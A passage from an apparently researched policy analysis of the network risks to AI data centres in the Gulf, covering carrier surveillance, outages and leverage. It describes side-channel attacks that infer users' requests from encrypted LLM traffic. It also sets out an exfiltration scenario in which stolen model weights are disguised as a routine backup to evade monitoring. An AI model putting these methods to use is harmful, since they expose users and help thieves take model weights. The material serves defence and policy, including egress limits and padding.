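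In 2026 researchers moved on to comparing attacks and studying AI agents, which call a model repeatedly to complete a task. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models and identified the model correctly 97.7% of the time. They also identified the type of request, such as programming or mathematics, 67.4% of the time in a stricter test that used only the answers to questions absent from the training data. Guessing would have been correct 16.7% of the time.

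An observer can also get some idea of what a user is asking for from the size of the encrypted prompt. Requests for a summary had a median encrypted size of 1,388 bytes, because users paste in the text they want summarized, while mathematics questions had a median of 78 bytes. Pouryousef and colleagues could identify the type of request from its size alone about half the time.

They also ran teams of two to five agents on ten kinds of task, from fixing bugs to analysing contracts, and identified the task up to 90.7% of the time. With all information about sizes removed, they could still identify it more than half the time from the order and timing of the agents' calls, compared with 10% by guessing. Much of this was done under laboratory conditions, with small models running on the researchers' own server and every task belonging to one of the ten kinds the software was built to recognise.

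*SkillWatermark* (2026) describes a different approach, which uses "skills", or add-on instructions for agents. A specially designed skill makes an agent produce distinctive traffic, which an observer can recognise from the size and direction of the packets alone. The attacker first has to get the user to install the skill, and owning the fibre doesn't help with that.

### What a carrier already has

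For most of these attacks, a carrier already has nearly everything it needs. Its network carries the traffic, and recording the size and time of each packet takes far less storage than recording the contents. It can collect training data by buying an account with the AI service and asking thousands of questions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about companies looking for unauthorised agents on their own computers, lists drawbacks of traffic analysis. An observer needs trained software for each agent and provider, gets only a probable answer and can't tell which user was responsible. A carrier can partly solve the last problem by looking up the customer's account, although a home or office connection may serve many people.

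What an observer can learn depends more on whether it can separate one conversation from the rest. At Stargate UAE, a service might answer a hundred million questions a day. If a typical answer had 670 tokens, an average of about 775,000 tokens would leave the campus every second. If the tenant sent them all through one encrypted tunnel to a gateway abroad, the carrier would see packets travelling between two addresses but couldn't tell which ones belonged to the same answer. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer can separate each conversation, so their success rates don't apply to such a tunnel. A tunnel offers much less protection when only one user is active, as might happen at four in the morning.

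A customer in Abu Dhabi is more exposed. If Etisalat provides a ministry's internet service, the ministry's traffic crosses Etisalat's network before it joins anyone else's. Even when hundreds of officials share one public address, their computers normally open separate TLS connections with different port numbers. The carrier can read those numbers and examine each connection individually, however well the tenant has mixed the traffic on its own links.

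The pharmacist's traffic passes first through an Indian carrier, which can distinguish that connection from other users' traffic. If the service decrypts the question at a machine in Mumbai and forwards it through a shared tunnel, the Emirati carrier sees only the tunnel's combined traffic. If the connection runs all the way to Abu Dhabi, the Emirati carrier, too, can pick it out by its address.

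An ordinary VPN may not solve the problem for a local customer. It hides the AI service's address, but if it carries only one conversation, packet sizes and timing stay much the same. The carrier may also be able to match bursts of traffic on the customer's line with bursts at the campus, because it sees the traffic at both ends.

### What the whole campus might reveal

The experiments described so far measured single conversations or small groups of agents. Research on homes is closer to the question of how a campus's activity varies over a day. *From Packets to Patterns* (2026) reviews earlier studies that used the timing and volume of encrypted traffic, along with the names of the servers contacted, to identify devices and describe what people in a house were doing. Traffic from a campus with millions of users is much harder to interpret, although some transfers are large and regular enough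 that they would stand out.

A carrier that can see changes in volume on the campus's links could plausibly make the following inferences. They are guesses, and each pattern has other possible causes.

| Pattern | What it might mean | What else might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Two terabytes arrive from California, then go out to other sites | The tenant is installing a new model | A dataset or a restored backup |
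| Twelve terabytes leave every few hours | A training run is saving checkpoints elsewhere | Routine backups of customers' files |
| Two sites exchange equal amounts every twenty seconds | They are training one model together | Storage systems copying data to each other |
| Those exchanges stop, then resume after a large transfer | The run failed and restarted from a checkpoint | Maintenance |
| Small packets increase on weekday mornings in India | The service has many office customers there | Automatic jobs that run at fixed times |

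The size of a transfer gives only a rough idea of the size of a model, because the number of bytes per parameter varies. But if another transfer of exactly the same size arrived six weeks later, the observer might reasonably guess it was a new version of the same design. This would interest a rival company, because a new version could mean that a launch was coming. The exchanges between sites could be more useful to a foreign intelligence service, because they might show how long a training run had lasted and how often it failed.

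Total volume is a poor guide to how many people use a text service. At about 200 bytes per token, including overhead, a hundred million answers a day would need an average of 1.2 gigabits per second. That is 1% of the traffic on a link that averages 120 gigabits per second, so the number of users could double without visibly changing the total. Counting packets would work better. If the rest of the traffic came in 1,500-byte packets, about one packet in fourteen would contain a token, and IPsec normally leaves the difference in size visible.

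Daily and weekly traffic patterns might show where the customers are. Saudi offices close on Friday and Saturday, for example, while most Indian offices are open on Friday. If the traffic isn't in a tunnel, the carrier can instead count the customers' IP addresses by country. The host state could also check its guesses about training against the campus's electricity use.

### Batching and padding

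The simplest defence is to send tokens in batches. McDonald and Bar Or found in simulations that batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested. At 50 tokens a second, five tokens take a tenth of a second, which a reader would hardly notice. But batches of five lowered the attack's score against one OpenAI model only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Some versions of Google's Gemini sent about 55 tokens at a time, and at the 10,000-to-1 ratio fewer than 1% of the alarms for them were correct. A service that sends the whole answer at once reveals only the answer's total length and how long it took, but the user has to wait.

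Random padding hides the length of each token better than the length of the whole answer. If a service adds between 0 and 15 random characters to every token, an observer can no longer tell a short word from a long one. But over an answer of 600 tokens, the random amounts mostly average out, and the observer can still estimate the total length to within about 113 characters, or 4% of the typical length of such an answer. Padding every record to the same size would remove this clue, but the observer could still count the records and time them.

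To hide the timing, a service can send one token at a fixed interval, or an empty message when no token is ready. Carlini and Nasr calculated that sending every 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but increase traffic by 50% to 300%. At 80 milliseconds, the extra traffic fell below 10%, but each token was delayed by 4 to 13 milliseconds. The service would still have to hide when the answer ended.

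Some recent defences address attackers other than the carrier. When a prompt begins with text that a service has recently processed, the service can reuse part of that work and start its answer sooner, so another customer can test guesses about someone's prompt by timing the replies. *Mirage* (2026) prevents this by delaying the start of answers to suspicious requests. It doesn't change the gaps between tokens, so a carrier could still analyse them.

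### Keeping the link full

A tenant can hide the traffic pattern on a link by sending the same amount of data all the time. *RFC 9347* (Hopps, 2023) defines IP Traffic Flow Security (IP-TFS), an internet standard for doing this inside an IPsec tunnel. The gateway sends packets of one size at a constant rate. It combines small packets that are waiting, splits packets that are too large, and adds filler when there isn't enough data. It encrypts the filler along with everything else.

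Older IPsec padding put only one original packet in each fixed-size packet, which wasted most of the space when the original was small. strongSwan's *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*, the documentation for a widely used IPsec program, describes combining and splitting packets as the main advantage of the newer IP-TFS method.

On a 400-gigabit link that averages 120 gigabits per second of traffic, the gateway has to add 280 gigabits per second of filler. The link then carries 3.3 times as much traffic as the tenant needs, and the filler adds about 3 petabytes a day in each direction. If the tenant has leased the whole wavelength, it has already paid for that capacity, so the extra cost is mainly in gateways fast enough to keep the link full. If the tenant pays by volume or shares the capacity with other customers, its bill could more than triple.

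A lower constant rate uses less bandwidth but slows large transfers. At 200 gigabits per second, filler falls to 80 gigabits per second and total traffic is 1.7 times the useful traffic. A 12-terabyte checkpoint that could cross an empty 400-gigabit link in 4 minutes would take 20 minutes using only the capacity otherwise occupied by filler, a delay that hardly matters for a backup. The tenant could also spread the delivery of a two-terabyte model over a whole day at 185 megabits per second, which would be very hard to notice on such a busy link even without filler.

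Hopps's standard also allows the rate to vary, partly so that a tunnel can slow down when the network is congested. If the gateway raised the rate whenever customers got busier, an observer could see the daily rhythm again. A tenant that wants to save capacity at night can avoid this by changing the rate at fixed times, whatever the load.

Optical encryption gives the same protection as an IP-TFS tunnel without adding traffic, because the optical signal always runs at full rate. However, the tenant has to control the transponders, and the encryption protects only the link between them, whereas an IP-TFS tunnel can continue to the tenant's own gateway.

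A constant-rate tunnel would be much cheaper for a local customer. A ministry with a thousand employees could run one to the campus at 100 megabits per second, which would be enough even if all of them were receiving answers at once. Etisalat would know that the ministry was connected to an AI service, but not how heavily the ministry used it or when officials were working late. The tunnel would have to start in the ministry's own building. If it started in Etisalat's exchange, Etisalat could still see the traffic rise and fall between the ministry and the exchange.

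An observer can see where a link begins and ends, how much it can carry, and when it fails, even if the link always runs at full rate. The carrier also knows when a tenant orders more capacity. If a tenant that has used one 400-gigabit wavelength for a year asks for four more to a new site, the carrier can guess that something large is about to start there, probably weeks before the first packet crosses the link.

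## How a carrier or state can cut, slow or reroute a campus's traffic

A carrier can disconnect a tenant's circuit, slow it down or reroute its traffic without decrypting any packets, so encryption keeps the tenant's data secret but doesn't guarantee its delivery. Ships' anchors and wars can have similar effects, and they have caused most of the known damage to international links in the Gulf.

### Disconnecting a circuit

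An engineer at Etisalat could remotely shut down a tenant's port in seconds. A second circuit from du wouldn't help if the government told both carriers to cut the tenant off.

Governments can disconnect a whole country or a single provider. Cloudflare's *Online outages* (2025) reports that Afghanistan went completely offline for 47 hours from 29 September 2025, after the Taliban had shut down fibre connections in up to 15 provinces. An Etisalat-branded mobile carrier stayed up during a half-hour interruption that day, then went offline with the rest of the country. Venezuela's regulator revoked the operating authority of one company, SuperCable, whose subscribers lost their connection half an hour after an email announced the end of the service.

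There doesn't seem to be a public case of the UAE or Saudi Arabia disconnecting a foreign company's data centre. Either state could do so by cutting only the tenant's circuits, which would leave the rest of the country online.

### Slowing it down

A carrier can also reduce a circuit's capacity. A 12-terabyte checkpoint that takes 17 minutes to send at 100 gigabits per second would take nearly six hours at 5 gigabits per second.

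On a shared service, a carrier can slow traffic considerably by dropping a few packets. Many programs treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slow down. With older congestion-control methods, a connection's speed is roughly proportional to 1/√*p*, where *p* is the share of packets lost. If the carrier drops one packet in a hundred instead of one in ten thousand, √*p* rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and the connection runs at about a tenth of its former speed. Newer methods react much less to losses, and a tenant can help compensate for the slowdown by opening hundreds of connections at once.

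A leased wavelength is harder to slow in this way because the carrier's optical equipment doesn't handle individual packets. The carrier could still interrupt the light for a few seconds several times a day and blame a faulty part.

### Late repairs and the Red Sea cuts

How long repairs take matters as much as how often cables break. Suppose a tenant uses three cables, and each works for two years on average before it breaks. If repairs take 15 days, each cable is out of service 2% of the time, and all three are out together for about four minutes a year. If repairs take 150 days, those figures rise to 17% and nearly two days. This assumes that the breaks are unrelated, which is optimistic in the Red Sea.

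On 24 February 2024, two working cables in the Red Sea failed about five minutes apart, and a third, already out of service, broke again. The leading explanation, according to Madory in *What Caused the Red Sea Submarine Cable Cuts?*, is that the *Rubymar*, a cargo ship crippled by Houthi missiles, dragged its anchor across them.

Yemen's rival authorities both claimed control over repairs. The Houthi telecom minister insisted that repair ships needed a permit. The internationally recognised government approved work on two cables but refused a permit for the third, AAE-1, because of a dispute with TeleYemen, one of the cable's owners (TechCentral). The government was investigating the owners' alleged ties to the Houthis and notified about 20 of them, including Etisalat's parent group and Mobily (TechCentral). AAE-1 came back into service in July, nearly five months after the break (TechCentral,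 *Finally, progress with Red Sea cable repairs*, 2024).

The ship that repaired AAE-1 belongs to E-Marine, a subsidiary of Etisalat's group. E-Marine also repairs cables inside the Gulf (Mauldin 2026, *Navigating Hostile Waters*). Access to these ships helps the UAE after an accident, because fewer than 20 ships worldwide are dedicated solely to repairs (Scientific American, *Iran’s cable threats expose the aging fleet that fixes the Internet*). In a dispute between a tenant and the host state, that access would give the state influence over the repair schedule as well as the circuit.

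Four more Red Sea cables failed on 6 September 2025. Cloudflare measured a drop of up to 28% in Etisalat's traffic that day. The median speed for du's customers fell from 25 megabits per second to as little as 9.8, and their median delay rose from 30 milliseconds to more than 60. Microsoft warned that Azure cloud customers might see longer delays, but said the next day that the problem was resolved, according to The Maritime Executive's *Subsea Cable Cuts in Red Sea Increase Data Delays* (2025). The monitoring company ThousandEyes found that traffic kept flowing over other paths, though more slowly. Repairs to three of the cables took five months, and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026, Mauldin reports.

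These measurements describe ordinary internet service. A tenant with its own wavelength on a broken cable would have lost the whole link until the carrier moved it to another cable, while a tenant on an intact cable might not have noticed anything.

### How routes change

When AAE-1 broke in 2024, some of Etisalat's traffic moved to other networks almost at once. Madory found that one of Etisalat's routes lost its connections through the Swedish carrier Arelion and Japan's NTT, and shifted to Telecom Italia, Singapore's Singtel and the American carrier Lumen. This kept the traffic moving, but it also gave different companies, and perhaps different governments, a chance to observe it.

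A carrier or state can use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to cut, slow or reroute a campus's traffic. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each with its own number. A network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. Each neighbour adds its own number and passes the announcement on, so a router in Mumbai learns a chain of networks that leads to the campus. If two announcements overlap, routers follow the one for the smaller block because it is more specific. If they cover the same block, each network applies its operator's commercial preferences first, and then usually picks the shorter chain.

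BGP has no built-in way to check that an announcement is true. Suppose a tenant announces a block of 1,024 addresses in Abu Dhabi, and a foreign carrier falsely announces 256 of them. Any network that accepts the false announcement will send traffic for those 256 addresses to the foreign carrier. The carrier can record the traffic, capturing at least the metadata, and can either discard it or, if it still has a working route to the campus, forward it there.

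On 24 February 2008, much of YouTube's traffic went to Pakistan for about two hours and got no further. Pakistan's government had ordered carriers to block the site, and Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a route to 256 of YouTube's addresses. Its Hong Kong provider, PCCW, passed the announcement on to the rest of the world. The global effect was probably a mistake. The Pakistani state owned most of Pakistan Telecom, while Etisalat held 26% and had management control.

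The main defence is RPKI, a system of digital signatures for internet addresses. The holder of a block of addresses signs a record specifying which network may announce the block and the smallest piece it may announce. Networks that check these records can reject an announcement from any other network. A record for YouTube's addresses would have exposed Pakistan Telecom's announcement as false, but only to networks that checked.

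RPKI checks only a route's origin, the last network in its path. An attacker can invent a path that ends with the tenant's network number, and the announcement will pass. The extra step makes the false route longer, so fewer routers choose it. But if the tenant's RPKI record permits smaller address blocks than the tenant announces, the attacker can announce one of those and attract traffic from every network that accepts it. Tenants should therefore authorize only the address blocks they announce. A newer type of record, which lists each network's legitimate providers, can catch many invented paths, but adoption is still at an early stage.

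Signatures can't stop a carrier that is legitimately on the route from diverting or cutting off traffic. Etisalat can send a tenant's traffic through any neighbouring network, or stop announcing the tenant's addresses so that the service disappears from the part of the internet that reaches it through Etisalat. A tenant with its own addresses can also announce them through du, but a tenant that has borrowed Etisalat's addresses can't easily take them to another carrier.

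A carrier can move a leased wavelength to another fibre, although BGP doesn't control the wavelength's route. Light in fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 20-kilometre detour adds 0.2 milliseconds to the round trip. The delay on a wavelength is normally so steady that the tenant could detect the change. On the public internet, ordinary variations in delay would hide a difference that small.

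### What a campus loses

A campus with no outside connection still has its chips, electricity and local storage, so training inside one site can continue and save its checkpoints there. The effect on other work depends on which links fail.

| Activity | Every outside link fails | Only international links fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training within one site | Continues | Continues |
| Training across sites in the UAE | Stops, or each site continues alone for a while | Continues |
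| Serving foreign customers | Stops | Stops |
| Serving local customers | Stops | Continues if logins and other support systems are also in the country |
| Administration from abroad | Stops | Stops |

Training across sites is the work most sensitive to lost capacity. If two sites exchange 2 terabytes every 20 seconds and their link falls from 800 gigabits per second to 80, each exchange takes 200 seconds instead of 20. If the chips must wait for each exchange, they sit idle about 90% of the time. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that idle time would cost about $6.5 million a day for 100,000 chips. The tenant could reduce the loss by letting each site train for longer between exchanges.

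Text services need so little capacity that they can keep running on a badly damaged network, and users would hardly notice an extra 30 milliseconds of delay. If every international link failed, the tenant could route requests from the pharmacist in Mumbai to a data centre in another country, provided it had spare chips there.

### Losing remote control

A tenant might plan to lock its systems or erase its model weights remotely if the host state tried to seize them. The command would have to cross the state-owned carrier's network, so the state could block it by cutting the international link first. The machines would still be running, with their encryption keys in memory, and the state could leave the domestic links up so that local users kept the service. For the first few hours, the tenant might not know whether the state was seizing its systems or a cable had broken.

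A safer design makes the servers stop unless they keep receiving permission to run. Every few hours, each server sends a random number to a system outside the host state, which signs the number together with an expiry time and returns it. If no valid reply arrives before the previous permission expires, the server erases its keys and stops. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old reply. The server also needs a protected clock, because someone with physical access could otherwise set the time back.

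With a six-hour expiry time, a shutdown as long as Afghanistan's would stop the whole campus, including training that didn't need an outside connection. With a three-day expiry time, the campus would keep running through such a shutdown, but anyone who seized the building could use the machines for up to three days. A short expiry time gives a host state that wants the campus running a reason to keep the links up, but it also lets Iran, or anyone else who can cut the links, stop the chips without attacking the building.

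A satellite connection makes a short limit more practical, since each permission is only a few hundred bytes. It would help most during a cable failure, because in a seizure the state could disconnect the dish or jam its signal. The tenant could also authorise staff on site to erase the keys, but those staff would be under the host state's authority and might be arrested for it.

American oversight would also be weaker if the campus lost its connection abroad. The real-time view of the chips there, which G42 is testing with US partners, would stop updating, so officials in Washington would lose sight of the chips when they most wanted to check them.

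### The war and the Strait of Hormuz

The 2026 war has delayed new cables and repairs, though there seem to be no confirmed reports of deliberate cable damage in the strait. Work on 2Africa's Gulf branch stopped in March, when its French contractor, Alcatel Submarine Networks, declared force majeure, a contract term for events outside a company's control. Most of the cable was already on the seabed, but the last five kilometres to the beach were unfinished, according to The Maritime Executive's *Why Network Engineers Are Worried if Strait of Hormuz Crisis Persists*. Only one of E-Marine's five ships was inside the Gulf that month, Mauldin noted. With the strait closed, that ship would have had to handle every repair there.

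In May, Iran's military spokesman said the country would charge fees for internet cables. *Iran eyes a new source of power* (Salem and Tamimi, 2026) describes a plan in media linked to the Revolutionary Guards. Cable companies would pay for licences, American technology companies would have to follow Iranian law, and Iranian firms would get a monopoly on repairs. US sanctions bar the technology companies from paying. Mauldin told Salem and Tamimi that only two of the cables, Falcon and Gulf Bridge International, pass through Iranian waters, although Mauldin's article in March had put all of them on the Omani side. A law professor told Salem and Tamimi that Iran had to respect its contracts for existing cables but could set conditions for new ones in its territorial sea.

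The maritime intelligence company Windward said that the threat of fees had led Alcatel to pause all its repairs in the region. Alcatel hadn't replied when The National (2026) reported this. Windward's later *Gulf Subsea Cable Repairs Pause as Iran Demands ‘Protection Fees’* describes repair crews as effectively paused, but its summary doesn't name Alcatel. Since E-Marine is responsible for repairs in the Gulf, a pause by Alcatel alone might not have stopped repairs there.

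The threats became more direct in October, when a senior Revolutionary Guards official said Iran could target seven cables beneath the strait. Two security officials then told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to attack cables if the United States and Israel struck again, and one said Iran would also try to prevent repairs (Al-Monitor's *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026)).

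Less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth passes through the Strait of Hormuz, but the risk to a particular campus depends on which country it is in. Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar have land connections but no submarine route that avoids the strait, according to CircleID's *Iran Escalates Threats Against Gulf Undersea Internet Cables*. The UAE is less exposed because most of its cables land at Fujairah, outside the strait. Saudi Arabia gets most of its bandwidth from the Red Sea, so its campuses are more exposed to disruption off Yemen.

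Fujairah is still within reach, however. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran suspected of sending ships to map, operate against undersea internet cables* relays a Financial Times report that Windward tracked at least four ships moving strangely near cables in the Gulf of Oman. An Iranian fishing boat lingered near two of the cables from 21 to 26 October. Windward thought the ships might have been mapping the cables or placing mines, but ship tracks alone can't confirm either.

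Landing stations may be easier targets than the cables themselves. The consultant Mike Constable told Scientific American that Iran could attack the stations with drones without necessarily risking its own connections, whereas an anchor dragged through the strait might cut cables that Iran also uses. Because the UAE's cables are concentrated at Fujairah, a single attack there could do more damage.

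### More cables, land routes and satellites

Extra routes help when a ship or a missile breaks one, but most still depend on a state-owned carrier or a regulator's permission.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Who could still cut the campus off |
|---|---|---|
| Another submarine cable | A break in one cable | The carrier at the landing station |
| SONIC, through Saudi Arabia and Oman | Trouble in the strait or southern Red Sea | stc, Ooredoo and, for a UAE campus, Etisalat or du |
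| SilkLink, through Syria | Breaks in the Red Sea | stc or the Syrian authorities |
| WorldLink, through Iraq and Turkey | Trouble in the strait or the Red Sea | Its private owners or a state on the route |
| Satellite | Broken fibre on land or at sea | The satellite operator or the regulator |

Ponraj warns in *Anchors Aweigh, Networks Down* that cables with apparently different routes can share physical infrastructure, so one accident may damage several. A tenant relying on a second cable therefore needs to check whether it shares ducts or landing stations with the first, as well as comparing their routes on a seabed map.

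Land routes avoid anchors, but they may lack the capacity to carry all the traffic if several submarine cables fail, and fighting can damage them too, as Mauldin points out. SilkLink would run 4,500 kilometres and end at a landing station in the Syrian port of Tartus. Hancock reports that its first phase is due to start within 18 to 24 months of February 2026.

WorldLink would diversify ownership the most. Its backers are three private companies, Tech964 Holding, DIL Technology and Breeze Investments, and its planned capacity is 900 terabits per second, according to Thompson (2026) of S&P Global. Construction is due to take five years, and the war may delay it. The sea section would avoid the Strait of Hormuz but still cross the Persian Gulf within Iran's reach.

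Satellite links avoid all these routes but can also fail. Cloudflare reports that Starlink lost service for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025 because of a software problem. Such an outage would hardly matter if the satellite link was only a backup for administrators, unless the fibre had failed at the same time. The UAE could also withdraw Starlink's licence.

### Would the host state use the link as leverage?

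The UAE has strong commercial reasons to keep the campus connected. It wants to sell AI services abroad, and G42 would probably lose rent if a tenant left. Foreign customers would notice a cut-off within minutes, and other companies would reconsider their plans to build there. The United States could respond by withholding chips, and the tenant could stop sending new versions of its models. The government also seems to take reliability seriously, since the licences of Etisalat and du require them to diversify their routes.

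But a government can gain from a threat without carrying it out. A deadline like the one in the BlackBerry dispute would pressure an AI company that served many of its customers from the campus, though the UAE would also be threatening one of its own largest investments.

A carrier or state risks less with smaller delays and can deny them more easily. A carrier could take an extra month to connect a new site, and the regulator could delay approval for an encryption device. The tenant would struggle to prove that either delay was deliberate. A contract with fixed repair times and penalties would help against ordinary neglect, but center3's terms exclude liability for government actions, and other carriers may insist on similar clauses.

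The commercial incentive is also weakest in the crises that should worry a tenant most, because future rent would count for less if relations with Washington collapsed, or if the UAE came under attack and needed the chips or bandwidth for itself. A tenant with spare capacity elsewhere could redirect its customers within minutes. Moving a large training run would be harder. The tenant could send the checkpoint abroad in 17 minutes if the link still worked, but finding 100,000 free chips in another country might take months.

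## What network exposure adds to the risk of stolen model weights

A carrier that can cut or reroute a campus's traffic could also help someone steal a tenant's model weights. A thief could copy the weights while the tenant is sending them to the campus, but this requires the encryption keys or a failure of the encryption. A thief could also take the weights from a server inside the campus and send them out over the network, and a carrier that took part could hide the transfer or speed it up.

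Some very valuable model weights are probably already in the UAE. In November 2025 Microsoft wrote that its chips there gave customers access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Straits Times reported that Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, expects Stargate UAE to be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models.

### How long a transfer takes

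A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the link gives the time needed to send it.

| Link speed | 8 bits per parameter | 4 bits per parameter | 1 bit per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 12 days |

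The smaller sizes matter because a thief may not need a perfect copy. The American research organisation RAND notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that models still perform decently at 4 bits per parameter. In models that divide their work among specialised parts, the theft of even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that a model's useful size is no more than a tenth of its actual size.

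*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress weights to about 1 bit per parameter, then retrain the model after the theft. Retraining takes chips, which a government with its own AI campus is likely to have.

### Copying weights in transit

When a tenant sends a terabyte of new weights to Abu Dhabi at 100 gigabits per second, someone with a tap on the route can record all of it in 80 seconds. If the weights are encrypted, the recording is useless without the keys. RAND considers encryption in transit a basic measure and places it in the second of its five security levels, which is meant to stop opportunistic professional hackers.

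Experts are less sure that encryption is enough against a powerful state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a set of draft rules for AI companies that want to withstand attacks from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It requires at least two encryption devices, from different suppliers, on every link between sites, but lists as an open question whether anyone can adequately secure a long-distance connection against such a state. It also requires large transfers from the systems that hold the weights to travel on encrypted physical media.

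A tenant in the Gulf could do the same. A courier could take an encrypted drive to Abu Dhabi while the keys travelled separately, so the telecom carrier would never handle the weights. Customs officers might copy the drive, but they couldn't read it. This would be practical for a new version every few weeks, even if the tenant had to supply several sites.

Thiergart and colleagues don't allow a network to directly connect the systems that hold weights at different sites. This restriction would make it much harder to train one model across several sites, as the UAE might want to do if it splits up its campus. They suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media. Two sites that combined their corrections every twenty seconds would have to change their training method completely.

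### Using the network as the way out

Suppose a foreign hacker has taken over an administrator's account at the campus and reached the weights. The tenant's monitoring software looks for large transfers to unfamiliar addresses. If the hacker also controls equipment at Etisalat, they can encrypt the weights with a key the tenant doesn't have, send them to a familiar address, such as the tenant's backup site in Virginia, and use that equipment to copy the packets as they pass. The transfer then looks like another backup in the tenant's logs.

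Someone working for the carrier could also provide a route out that bypasses the tenant's gateway, if an accomplice connected a server to a spare fibre in the room where the carrier's cables enter the building. The weights could be copied out in 80 seconds, and probably only a physical check of the cables would reveal the connection. For sites that need protection from insiders and criminal groups, RAND recommends a thorough sweep for unauthorised devices about once a month. At its highest security level, it recommends inspecting equipment about once a week for replaced cables, among other things.

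In both examples, the thief first has to reach the weights without the carrier's help. That help then makes the theft harder to notice and gives the tenant less time to stop it.

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the campus in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. At 1 megabit per second, a thief would have to stay hidden for 93 days to steal a full trillion-parameter model.

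Data also has to leave the campus to reach customers, although text takes up little space. If Stargate UAE sent 100 million answers a day at 3 kilobytes each, they would total 300 gigabytes. With a daily cap at that level, a thief who used all of it could take the one-terabyte model in a little over three days, while one who used only 5% would need 67 days.

The position of the cap matters a great deal because the service sends each token separately with its own addressing, which expands the same answers to about 13 terabytes a day. A cap at the campus gateway would have to allow for all of that traffic, and the weights could then leave in less than two hours. A tenant should therefore measure the output close to the servers that run the model, before the service adds this overhead.

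Compression helps the tenant more than the thief, because text usually shrinks much more than weights do. If the tenant compressed its answers to a tenth of their size, it could lower the cap to 30 gigabytes a day, and a thief who used all of it would need 33 days to take the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also describes a design in which the most capable model sends only very short answers to a weaker model, which writes the text the customer sees. A tenant could keep the stronger model in the United States and put only the weaker one in Abu Dhabi. Nobody could then steal the stronger model's weights from the Gulf, though customers would wait longer for answers.

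Operators can also block any outgoing message that doesn't answer an incoming request. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends this along with identity checks on customers, because a thief then has to start the transfer from outside. A state could still open many accounts under false names and request the weights in small pieces hidden in the answers.

An egress limit conflicts most directly with training. A tenant that sends a 12-terabyte checkpoint abroad every few hours can't cap its output at 300 gigabytes a day. The tenant could set a separate, higher limit for the backup link, but a thief would then try to use that link.

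The tenant also has to control the device that enforces the limit, because if it relies on having bought a slow circuit, the carrier can speed that circuit up. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a copy out by hand. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and fills in about eight minutes at 2 gigabytes per second. Searching staff, disabling server sockets and encrypting the stored weights can make this harder, but those measures depend on the building's security.

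The host state has influence over the building's owner as well as the carriers, so the network is only one of several ways it could get weights out. A distant government with no one on site depends much more on the network, so egress limits mainly protect against that kind of attacker.

### What RAND recommends against states

RAND based its five levels on interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and people from AI companies. Each level adds to the ones below it.

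| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Main network measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Opportunistic professional hackers | Encryption whenever weights travel |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, and low output limits for staff who run their own code |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | A hardware limit on all continuous output, for example 5% of the weights' size per year |
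| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, or special hardware that can run a model but can't release its weights |

For a one-terabyte model, RAND's example limit at level 4 allows 50 gigabytes of output a year, or about 13 kilobits per second. Stargate UAE's hundred million daily answers would use up the year's allowance in four hours. RAND lets a company apply the limit to each protected group of machines separately, so a large campus could have a larger total. But each group would hold its own copy of the weights, so a thief who controlled twenty groups could take a different twentieth from each and have the whole model within a year.

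At level 5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network in any form, including on drives. At this rate, a one-terabyte model could still leave in twenty months, and a 4-bit copy in ten. RAND partly addresses this by requiring several people to approve each removal. A company serving the public would need the special hardware instead, and RAND knew of none that existed in 2024.

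Some of the experts thought output limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. RAND concluded that standard products and practices could not yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Nearly every Gulf tenant that sells access to a model will have one.

Thiergart and colleagues propose disconnecting a company's whole network from the outside world. Their draft covers only internal systems, which avoids the conflict with serving customers, and is intended mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research on its own. It would not cover a campus built to answer questions from half the world.

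Egress limits also protect only large files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal techniques and design knowledge. Someone can pass on an important idea in a short conversation or by showing a screen. RAND therefore considers such insights harder to protect than weights, though it thinks companies can reduce the risk substantially. A Gulf carrier that listened to an engineer's ordinary phone calls might learn something valuable without any large data transfer.

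### What AI companies promise

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave one of the clearest public accounts of egress limits. It described more than 100 security controls, including preliminary limits on the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold its weights. Its software can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to fall over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to remove the weights before anyone noticed.

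These controls were mainly for sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Under its 2025 safety policy, Anthropic likewise asked whether its weights were highly protected against non-state attackers. The policy excluded insiders working for a state. A carrier employee acting on government orders, or an engineer under police pressure, is closer to those insiders than to the attackers the policy covered.

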